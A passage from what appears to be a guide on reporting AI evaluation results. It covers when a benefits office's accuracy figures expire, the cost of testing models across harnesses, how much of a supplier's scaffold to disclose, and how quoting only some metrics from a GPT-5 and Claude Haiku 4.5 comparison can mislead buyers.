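| Expires | When the handbook or index changes | When the model, prompts, tools, settings or handbook change | On any of these changes, a change in the law or website, or after 30 November 2026 |

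Below the table, the office would break down the 160 failures in the public service by cause, so that other offices can adjust the figure. It would also list what it did not test: other models, other offices, repeated attempts at the same question, and people who try to extract somebody else's details.

The intervals cover only how far the result might differ with another 1,000 questions or claimants of the same sort, not mistakes by the scorer. One disagreement in 100 checks is compatible with a scorer error rate of up to about 5%, which is more than the interval's margin of about two points either way. The office would therefore improve the pipeline figure more by checking another 500 verdicts than by writing another 500 questions.

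The office should choose the rows and the main figure before the test. The 84% for questions about starting a job doesn't appear, because the office has not yet confirmed it with new questions.

An expired figure may still be right, but nobody has checked it for the current version. If the supplier replaces the model in September, the office can rerun the 1,000 questions in an afternoon and renew the pipeline column. It can't renew the last column that way, because claimants might read the new model's answers differently. If the model updates automatically, the figure may expire without anyone noticing, so the expiry condition is of little use unless the pipeline's version number comes from the software's own log.

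### Cost, secrecy and selective quotation

Testing several models in several scaffolds can be cheap. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and harness for a total of $215.79, or about 12 cents a run, although the 1,800 runs would have taken 84 hours one after another. The full harness cost only about 10% more than the minimal one, because it sent the models much less text. These figures exclude the work of building three harnesses, and distinguishing the models from one another would have taken more runs.

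Other tests cost far more. ARC Prize's two best runs of GPT-6 Astra together cost about $45,000, so testing a second model of similar price in the same two harnesses would bring the total to about $90,000. A university group or a small auditor may not be able to afford that. The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often lack money and computing power, and leaves open whether a reduced version of an evaluation counts as good practice.

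Some decisions need only part of the grid. The benefits office is choosing among three models for its own scaffold, so it needs to test only three of the nine combinations. A company that wants to advertise its model as better for agents in general should pay for testing the other six.

Suppliers may object that their scaffold is a trade secret, and it may well be what sets their product apart. Most fields of the Harness Card concern settings and policies, so a supplier could complete much of it without publishing code or the wording of its prompts. A rival could still learn something from the rules for retries or memory. Suppliers could instead disclose such details in confidence. Article 55 makes trade secrets in companies' documentation subject to the Act's confidentiality rules, and a buyer could similarly ask an auditor to inspect the scaffold under a contract.

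An office buying a finished assistant can test it on the office's own questions without seeing the scaffold, provided the supplier identifies the version and gives notice of changes. A supplier can also keep the scaffold private and publish a score under the product's name. But if the supplier credits the score to the model, it needs to disclose the scaffold's details so that others can check how much the scaffold contributed.

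Reporting several figures lets people quote the one they like. For each model in the repaired ComtradeBench, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues calculated the average score, the average of the worst fifth of runs, and the share of runs that scored at least 0.9.

| Model | Average score | Average of the worst fifth | Runs scoring at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.720 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.799 | 60% |

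The averages are almost equal, but a salesperson for GPT-5 could truthfully quote the last column, and one for Claude Haiku the column before it. A buyer whose staff check every result might reasonably prefer GPT-5, because more of its work needs little correction, while a buyer with no such checks should worry more about the worst runs. Publishing only the average would prevent selective quotation, but it would also hide the difference these two buyers need to know about.

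Readers without technical training are most exposed to this. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, legal compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to consider such readers. They may never see the full table, and publishing it does not always prevent mistakes, as the news reports on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

A report is harder to misquote if it includes a short sentence that states the unit and that readers can copy. For the benefits office, it might read: "In June 2026, 84% of the first 1,000 people to use the online assistant left with the right answer; in a test on questions written by staff, the figure was 91%."
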